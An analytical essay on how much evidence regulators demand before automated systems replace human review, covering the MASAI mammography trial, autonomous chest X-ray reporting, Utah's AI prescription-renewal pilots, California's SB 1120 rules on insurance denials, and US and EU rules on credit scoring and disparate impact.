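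The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, through a route for new kinds of device. Its decision created a category that later products could join by showing that they were substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA cleared two competitors, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The burden of proof stayed with the manufacturer, but each newcomer knew much better than IDx had what evidence would satisfy the FDA.

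### The reading that MASAI removed

The Swedish MASAI trial removed much less human work per patient. It dropped only the second radiologist's reading of mammograms that its software rated low-risk or intermediate-risk, so at least one radiologist still read every image. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group, compared with 109,692 in the control group.

The software also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists, according to Lund University. MASAI thus tested two changes together, removing a reader and helping those who remained. A hospital that dropped the second reader without adopting the markings couldn't rely on the result.

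Earlier results showed that screening detected more cancers in the AI group, but some of these might never have caused harm. A better test of whether the remaining radiologists missed anything dangerous is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and their colleagues reported the interval cancer counts in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

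HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These rates correspond to 82 and 93 cancers, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had set a noninferiority margin of 20%, so the upper limit had to be below 1.20. The trial met this requirement, but two more interval cancers in the AI group would have made it fail.

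At the control group's rate, the 20% margin amounts to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Whether this is acceptable depends on what else the programme gains. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Epocrates reports specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come with a higher rate of false alarms.

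Some of the publicity went further. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the following years. That figure comes from the ratio of 0.88, whose confidence interval also includes an 18% increase. There were 43 cancers of aggressive subtypes with AI and 59 without, an encouraging difference that could be due to chance. MASAI met its burden of proof because the investigators only had to rule out a substantial loss. They would have failed if they had needed to show fewer interval cancers.

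The trial was also limited to one AI system, one manufacturer's mammography machines and fairly experienced radiologists. No statistical test can make up for this, so a programme with different machines or less experienced readers would need some evidence of its own.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, goes further than the software in MASAI by removing the only radiologist from some cases. It writes the final report for chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. In 2022 it received a CE mark, which allows a manufacturer to sell a product in the EU. For a device in ChestLink's risk class, an independent certification body must first review the manufacturer's evidence.

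Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested AI software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialist chest radiologists decided which images were abnormal. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal cases. This comparison somewhat favors the software, because radiologists often leave out old or unimportant findings on purpose.

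The software was so cautious that it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the images, so most of the radiologists' work would have remained. A hospital could save more time by letting the software clear less certain cases, but the software would then miss more abnormalities.

The study used existing images and did not follow patients to see whether missed findings harmed them. A CE mark also does not settle whether a hospital may use the software this way. EU radiation-protection law makes a doctor or another qualified practitioner responsible for the clinical evaluation of an X-ray. A hospital therefore has to consider how its own country applies that rule, and may still need a human signature even if the manufacturer proves that the software works.

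### Utah's staged trial of prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system called Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The patient answers questions online and pays $4. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. Utah waived the relevant rules through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets companies test technology under temporary exemptions. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement removes the physician in stages:

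| Phase | Cases | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Later accounts describe different thresholds. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that Doctronic had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before leaving phase one. The office can amend the plan in writing, which may explain the difference. The difference matters because 250 patients in total would be little more than one per drug, but 250 per class would include a reasonable number taking blood thinners, for example. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10% of cases, while the agreement requires review of all 1,000.

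The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI but doesn't say what rate is high enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, but there is no published standard for meeting it.

Utah set an agreement threshold for its second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires that physicians agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion can pass the first phase with at most four disagreements, in which case the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. It can pass the second with at most nine, which would lower that limit to about 1.7%.

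Neither pilot's first phase can reveal much about rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously injure a patient, there is a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals would include no such case. The cases in phase two would help detect such harm, but the reviewer would then find the mistake after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

### What the Utah results measure

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. If the company must complete 250 renewals in each of nine classes to leave phase one, it needs at least 2,250, far more than it had completed. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

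Doctronic has publicly described its results as 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In the 97% figure, a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approved it.

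The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If two physicians, judging independently, would each wrongly approve 30% of unsafe renewals, 51% of those renewals would get at least one approval. Physicians disagree, so one objection doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, but a fairer study would also send the second physician a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

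On either measure, Doctronic would fall short of the 98% agreement Utah requires of Legion. The two pilots cover different drugs and may define agreement differently, so this doesn't establish that Legion's system is safer. But whether physicians keep checking Doctronic's decisions may depend on the pass mark chosen.

The agreement rate also can't reveal mistakes that come from missing information, because the physicians judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests. In an article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues point out that public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. If a patient forgets to mention a worrying test result, the AI and the reviewer may agree on the same unsafe renewal.

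The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to patients' records from their usual doctors. It compares the ideal of having those records with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic notes in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. Compared with a rushed renewal of that kind, the AI's questions about side effects and other drugs might be an improvement. It would be much harder for the AI to improve on a doctor who knows the patient, reads the record and asks for a blood test.

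The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doing so could help patients, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then apply to an older, more cautious version.

### Who had to persuade Utah

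Before its prescription-renewal system launched in Utah, Doctronic gave the state a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the system went live.

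Doctronic could have produced such data without renewing any prescriptions. It could have processed old requests, or new ones alongside physicians, and compared the decisions. The state answers that phase one does much the same safely, because a physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. That is a good argument as long as the physicians review carefully. Phase one also lets Doctronic collect evidence under realistic conditions, with patients who have a reason to answer the questions.

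The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, in which they complained that nobody had consulted the board beforehand. The state refused, mainly because of the physician review, and said that other medical professionals had assessed the plan. The critics thus had to give the state a reason to stop a pilot that was already running. But Doctronic's permission is weak, because the office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, without having to prove that the AI has harmed anyone.

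In its early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefits. Most measures of benefit were due in later phases. The state has since begun an independent review, which Nonalgorithmic says relies on ten volunteer clinicians. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Nolla and August AI in addition to Doctronic's and Legion's.

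The federal position is less clear. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, so Doctronic can't easily use the exclusion for software that advises clinicians, especially once physicians stop approving each renewal. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives consider the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but has indicated that it plans a hands-off approach. A company may therefore have to satisfy Utah but not meet the standard the FDA set for IDx-DR.

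### Insurance denials that need a clinician

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may help a health insurer review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law gives companies no way to obtain an exemption by presenting evidence.

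Under the law, a physician must sign each denial even if the insurer runs a trial twice as large as MASAI and shows that its software makes fewer mistakes than its physicians. Only the legislature can change this default. Other states have similar rules. Texas prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, and Nebraska prohibits them from relying on AI alone. In Arizona, a medical director must review each denial individually.

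SB 1120 requires a human to make the decision when care is denied, but not when it is approved. This asymmetry makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. It also counteracts the insurer's financial interest in refusing care.

Requiring only a doctor's signature would not achieve much. ProPublica (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that the insurer's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer identified the claims for rejection, and the doctors signed off on them in batches. Cigna said the process covered only routine, low-cost services and took place after patients had received them.

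SB 1120 is meant to prevent nominal reviews by specifying what the clinician must consider, and nobody can consider all of that in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to show how often their clinicians overrule the software. Regulators can inspect the insurer's tools and records, but a patient who suspects a nominal review doesn't have the timestamps that would show how long it took.

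### Comparing the standards of proof

| Case | Human check at issue | Comparator | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated decision support in the US | Clinician's review of the advice | None | The clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice |
| IDx-DR | Specialist's interpretation of the eye images | Reading centre | Targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity |
| MASAI | Second reading of most mammograms | Two radiologists | Interval cancers no more than 20% higher |
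| ChestLink in the Danish study | Only reading of X-rays it clears | Three chest radiologists | No fixed pass mark in the study |
| Doctronic | Physician's approval of a renewal | Physicians reviewing the same information | "Consistent safety", with no published pass mark |
| SB 1120 | Clinician's decision to deny care | None | No evidence is sufficient |

MASAI has the strongest evidence because it followed the women to see who developed cancer. If the software and the radiologist both missed a tumour, it could still appear in the results as an interval cancer. In Doctronic's agreement rate, a mistake shared by the software and the clinician would count as a success. The evidence for IDx-DR and ChestLink falls between the two. Experts with better images or more time established the right answer, but nobody followed the patients to see what happened to them.

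Sensitivity can also make the systems look safer than their error rate among cleared patients does. Of the 581 patients whom IDx-DR cleared in its trial, 25 (4.3%) had more than mild retinopathy. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared in the Danish study, ten (7.7%) were abnormal. ChestLink had the higher error rate despite its higher sensitivity because 72% of the X-rays in its study were abnormal, while only 24% of the patients in the IDx-DR trial had more than mild retinopathy. The two error rates aren't directly comparable as measures of harm, since some X-ray abnormalities are trivial and a patient with retinopathy may be fine until the next test. But the difference shows why a regulator should ask which patients the software will be used on before accepting a sensitivity figure.

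Software that replaces more of a clinician's work doesn't always have more evidence behind it. The MASAI trial kept a radiologist on every case and still needed more than 100,000 women. Doctronic could eventually handle at least 90% of prescription renewals without a physician, after physicians had reviewed far fewer cases. Part of this difference is reasonable, because cancer is rare in screening and a trial needs many women to find enough cases. But serious harm from a renewed prescription is probably rare too, and Utah's first two phases are too small to measure it.

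The cases also differ in which answer the machine may give alone. Under SB 1120, software can approve a treatment, but only a human can deny one. Doctronic's AI can likewise approve a renewal and sends doubtful cases to a physician, but the more dangerous mistake in Utah is usually a wrong approval, such as renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer. IDx-DR and ChestLink also pass suspicious cases to a human and clear the others themselves, so no specialist sees the patients they miss. Reserving refusals for humans protects patients from a bad denial but not from software that wrongly approves a drug or clears a sick patient.

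## Credit scoring without a loan officer

US federal law lets a lender's software refuse a loan without anyone reading the application, whereas California doesn't let a health insurer's software deny treatment by itself. Lenders never had to prove that they could do without loan officers, because no federal law required loan officers.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 restricts the grounds on which a lender can refuse credit. It originally ruled out sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds. Lenders can otherwise assess applications however they like. The official commentary in the Code of Federal Regulations applies the law to "all methods of credit evaluation", whether by a person or a scoring system.

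In the 1970s the obvious danger was the loan officer, who might discount a married woman's income because he expected her to have children and stop working. A scorecard that gave every applicant the same points for the same income gave him less opportunity to do this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes most of the rules under the Act, still takes a similar view. Its commentary in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) says scoring systems generally treat applicants "objectively" and warns that unequal treatment could occur when lenders combine them with "individual discretion".

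The choice was also rarely between a person and a machine, because many lenders that relied on human judgment already considered a statistical credit score, as a Federal Reserve report to Congress pointed out. If an officer almost always followed the score, dismissing the officer removed only a nominal check.

### Four conditions for a sound scoring system

Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under ECOA, does require evidence from some lenders. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", using key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must meet four conditions:

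1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
2. Its developers designed it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts and operating costs.
3. They developed and validated it using accepted statistical principles and methods.
4. The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its ability to predict.

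The regulation doesn't specify how often a lender must revalidate its scoring system. The CFPB suggests comparing the rate of late payments across score ranges, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original validation. A lender can buy a system built on other companies' data, but it must validate the system on its own customers once it has enough of them.

None of Regulation B's conditions requires lenders to compare the system with a loan officer or sets a minimum accuracy. Suppose a lender divides 100,000 borrowers into two equal groups by score, and 5.0% of the higher-scoring group and 5.4% of the lower-scoring group default. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is statistically significant, but the score would be almost useless for deciding who gets a loan. Such a system would lose lenders money, which gives them a much stronger reason to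 avoid it than Regulation B does.

The only advantage of meeting the definition is that the lender can use age to predict repayment, though it still can't count age against anyone aged 62 or over. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* explains that an automated system that doesn't meet the definition is still legal, and that the definition doesn't matter if the system ignores age. Regulation B classifies a system that doesn't meet it as "judgmental", even if no person exercises any judgment. Such a system can consider age only to assess a relevant part of creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower will soon retire and lose part of their income.

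The lender therefore bears a burden of proof, but it can avoid that burden by leaving age out of its scoring system. If it uses age, it keeps the validation records itself and normally shows them to outsiders only during an examination or lawsuit.

### The reasons for a refusal

Regulation B also requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender must usually notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Telling someone that their score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be factors that the system scored, and according to the commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

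The commentary offers two ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 170:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Credit card balances | 40 | 52 | −12 |
| Income | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Repayment history | 60 | 58 | +2 |
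| Total | 170 | 200 | −30 |

The lender would list time in the current job first and card balances second. The other method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. If that average is 25 points for time in the job and 60 for card balances, the order reverses. With 50 factors, the choice of method could change which four appear in the notice. Ranking factors is even harder with machine-learning models, because the effect of one factor may depend on many others and there is no fixed table of points.

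The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against the applicant or how much it would have to change. The notice can still help applicants find wrong data. Someone who has never missed a payment can see that "delinquent accounts" must be a mistake, and can dispute the entry with the credit bureau under another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But applicants can't tell from the notice whether the system gives too much weight to a correct entry, or whether it refuses women more often than men who are equally likely to repay. Neither law gives applicants a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

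### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have asked for more evidence than Regulation B requires. From 2011 their main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. It also called for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a faulty model changed.

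On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps most of these principles and still generally places validation before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if the bank takes precautions such as limiting that use. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

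The new guidance is less strict for banks, however. Failing to follow it will not by itself "result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on both. Most lenders are not banks. The CFPB estimates that Regulation B covers about 12,000 depository institutions, such as banks and credit unions, and 482,000 other creditors.

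The guidance also deals mainly with the bank's losses. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models. A bank that lends to someone who can't repay loses much of the loan, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it loses only the profit. A model that often refuses creditworthy applicants can therefore look quite safe to the bank while causing those applicants serious trouble.

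### How disparate-impact proof works

Until July 2026, Regulation B gave applicants a way to challenge a lending practice without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this theory disparate impact, and Regulation B called it the "effects test". The US Supreme Court developed it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). It has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
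2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The challenger shows that the lender could meet that need as well by less harmful means.

Suppose a lender's software approves 700 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, and a challenger traces much of the gap to a rule that counts career breaks against applicants. The lender loses unless it can justify the rule, for example with evidence that 4% of its borrowers default now and 6% would without the rule. If it does, the challenger can present a different model that looks at recent income instead of career breaks, and approves 690 men and 590 women with the same 4% default rate. The lender loses if this evidence holds up, but the challenger has to prove it, so the lender wins if nobody can tell whether the alternative works as well.

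It was less clear how much the lender had to prove about its business need. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that the employer only had to produce evidence of a justification, while the workers kept the burden of persuasion. Congress reversed this rule for employment cases in 1991 but did not make the same change to ECOA.

The test suited automated lending because it didn't depend on anyone's state of mind. It also gave lenders a reason to look for less harmful models before anyone sued them.

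### The CFPB removes the test

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that the test does not apply under ECOA. Lenders can still violate the Act by using a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic, but only if they designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

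The CFPB based the change mainly on the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and gave great weight to the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which refers to the effect of an action. ECOA has no such phrase and prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. The Federal Reserve had adopted the effects test because of congressional reports, which the CFPB considered too weak to outweigh the text.

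The agency also argued that fear of liability could discourage lenders from trying new methods, or lead them to consider race and sex to even out their results. It thought such balancing might be unconstitutional.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics pointed out that the Supreme Court had used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact in *Griggs*, shortly before Congress wrote ECOA. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee also told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide, "especially with respect to the allocations of burdens of proof". And under ECOA, courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that a violation can be unintentional.

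The critics have another good argument from the wording of the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court also applied disparate impact to the Act's section on home loans, although that section, like ECOA, has no phrase about effects. The CFPB replied that a nearby exemption for property appraisers showed that Congress had disparate impact in mind there, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. Both readings are plausible, but the CFPB probably has an advantage with the current Supreme Court because ECOA doesn't mention effects.

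The CFPB's practical case is weaker. It said the old test could make it harder to use AI to expand access to credit, but it had no data to estimate the savings for lenders or the benefits for borrowers. It also conceded that, without the test, lenders might refuse some people more often or charge them more. Since it believed the law left it no choice, it didn't have to show that borrowers would be better off.

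### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights group) and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May. Two of the others, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test models for discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule during the case, so lenders can follow it in the meantime. The parties will file their last written arguments on 12 January 2027, and the same blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court.

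The plaintiffs first have to show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that organisations usually find this harder than people who have lost money directly do. Someone refused a loan might have a clearer injury, but would struggle to prove that a less discriminatory model would have approved them.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which announced the suit, cites evidence that mortgage lenders refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants even after accounting for credit scores and income. Disparate-impact claims about mortgages can continue under the Fair Housing Act, so the new rule matters more for car loans, credit cards, student loans and business loans. One commenter told the CFPB that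 lenders automate most credit card and student loan decisions, so the federal disparate-impact test has disappeared from markets where few loan officers remain.

### Who must now prove what

| Claim | What the challenger must prove | What the lender must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination, any loan | The lender treated people worse because of a protected characteristic, or deliberately used a proxy for one | Usually a legitimate reason, once the challenger has presented enough evidence |
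| Disparate impact, home loan, under the Fair Housing Act | A particular policy causes the disparity and, if the lender justifies it, a less harmful alternative exists | The policy serves a valid interest |
| Disparate impact, other loan, under Regulation B | No such claim exists | Nothing |
| Disparate impact under state law | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

In the career-break example, the women would now have to prove that someone at the lender meant to disadvantage them. The evidence about approval rates and the better model might help, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. Intent is especially hard to prove when software has found the pattern, because a machine-learning system might find a combination of shopping habits that predicts default and also identifies women, without anybody at the company noticing.

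The change may also discourage lenders from testing their models for disparities, because a lender that finds one and keeps the model creates a record that a challenger could cite as evidence of intent. But many lenders still have to test because they also make home loans or operate in states that recognise disparate impact.

State law can apply to lenders that make no home loans. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models properly, and that its use of the average default rate at an applicant's college disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

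A private lawsuit under ECOA could also succeed. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), American courts have not deferred to agencies' interpretations of statutes, so a judge could find that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims regardless of Regulation B. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

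### When the score is the decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, including many credit refusals. But often one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on automated credit scoring in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and that person asked the bureau what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

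The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked.

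SCHUFA therefore can't avoid Article 22 just because an employee at the bank sends the refusal. It has to show that one of the article's exceptions applies. The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with poor scores almost certainly draws strongly on the scores, but the answer is less clear for a bank that refuses 60 after its staff examine payslips and savings. The evidence would be in the bank's files, so both the applicant and the credit bureau may have trouble proving their side.

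### What a credit bureau must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation of an automated assessment must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that the customer might not be able to pay. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment.

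The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form that the customer can understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet the requirement by explaining how the result would have changed if the customer's data had been different. For example, it could tell a customer that they would have passed if they had moved house once in the past three years instead of three times. Such an explanation is much more useful than an American notice that lists only "length of residence".

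If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This rule helps the customer produce evidence, but neither judgment requires a credit bureau to show that its scores are as accurate as a loan officer's assessment.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive was due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the directive gives the consumer a right to an explanation and to have the lender review the decision with human involvement. These rights apply even if the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee click "approve". The consumer has to request the explanation and review, just as users have to file content moderation complaints under the Digital Services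 Act.

### Underwriters against software

There is fairly good evidence that software can match loan officers, at least at making money. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied an experiment at a car lender that randomly assigned loan applications to a human underwriter or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit on average and were 6.8% less likely to default, in relative terms. If 20% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, about 18.6% of the algorithm's would.

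Because the assignment was random, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the result. The gap was larger for complex loans and where underwriters' own interests might conflict with the lender's. This suggests the algorithm did better partly because it could handle more information and wasn't influenced by relationships with car dealers.

But the algorithm also charged higher interest rates, which counts as success for the lender but makes borrowers pay more. The human underwriters might have done better if the experiment had measured how much borrowers paid or how many reliable people got a loan. The experiment also compared the algorithm with the staff of only one company. Another lender might be able to improve its underwriters' incentives instead of replacing them.

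*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's software with its human underwriters on loans the company had already bought. Unusually, the data therefore showed what happened to borrowers whom the software or the underwriters would have refused. The software predicted default more accurately and would have approved more people, especially from underserved groups. However, the researchers worked for Freddie Mac, which sold the software to lenders, and a lender had already approved every borrower in the sample.

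Replacing loan officers doesn't necessarily remove racial gaps. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) compared lenders' decisions with recommendations from underwriting software that wasn't told the applicants' race. The software was also less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and larger loans relative to the value of their homes. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals, leaving one or two percentage points, and at least part of that remainder came from risks the researchers couldn't observe directly.

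This is reassuring about how often loan officers deliberately discriminate, but it doesn't settle whether the software uses the best available measures of risk, which the third step of a disparate-impact case examines.

### The refused applicants whose repayment nobody sees

All of this evidence, like ordinary validation, is limited because a lender can find out whether an applicant repays only if someone lends them the money.

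Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and the software approves 6,000, of whom 300 (5%) default. Suppose also that the lender breaks even at a default rate of 15%. If 400 (10%) of the 4,000 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the software is refusing a group that would have been profitable. If 1,600 (40%) would have defaulted, it is right to refuse the group. The validation report would be the same in both cases because it compares predictions with outcomes only for the 6,000 borrowers.

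A lender can see its mistakes only in the loans that go bad. If it rejects someone who would have repaid, it has no record of the error. The first condition in Regulation B's definition refers to creditworthy and noncreditworthy *applicants*, but the lender has repayment records mostly for the applicants it approved.

The problem gets worse when software replaces a loan officer and learns from the officer's old decisions. Imagine 1,000 applicants with poor credit histories. The officer talks to all of them, approves 200 who have unusually secure jobs, and doesn't record why. Ten of the 200 (5%) default. The software learns from records that include this low default rate but not how the officer chose the borrowers, so it approves the next 1,000 applicants with poor histories. If 200 of them have secure jobs and default at the same 5% rate, while the other 800 default at 25%, the lender ends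 up with 210 defaults, or 21%.

In this example, the lender would soon notice its losses. But if the officer had wrongly refused nearly everyone from one neighbourhood, the software would have few repayment records from there to correct the prejudice, and might continue it indefinitely.

Lenders often use "reject inference", a set of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest method assumes that they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar records. This assumption can fail badly when the decision depended on something that isn't in the records, as the loan officer's example shows. Credit bureau data can show actual repayment, but only for refused applicants who got a loan from another lender.

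Inconsistency between loan officers can also provide evidence. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021) used the nearly random assignment of applications to examiners at a high-cost British lender to test for bias. Suppose a strict examiner approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 default, while a lenient one approves 700 of 1,000 similar applicants and 50 default. The extra 100 borrowers account for about 20 more defaults, so people whom only the lenient examiner would approve default at a rate of roughly 20%. The paper found bias against immigrants and older applicants when it used the lender's long-run profits as the measure, but not when it used the short-run measure by which the company evaluated its staff.

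If one program with a fixed cutoff replaces all the examiners, the lender loses the evidence that came from some examiners being slightly more lenient than others. It can get new evidence by approving a random sample of the people the software would refuse. If it lends to 1,000 of them and 100 default, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 8% to 12%. In the example with 4,000 refused applicants, that would be enough to show that the software was turning away good customers.

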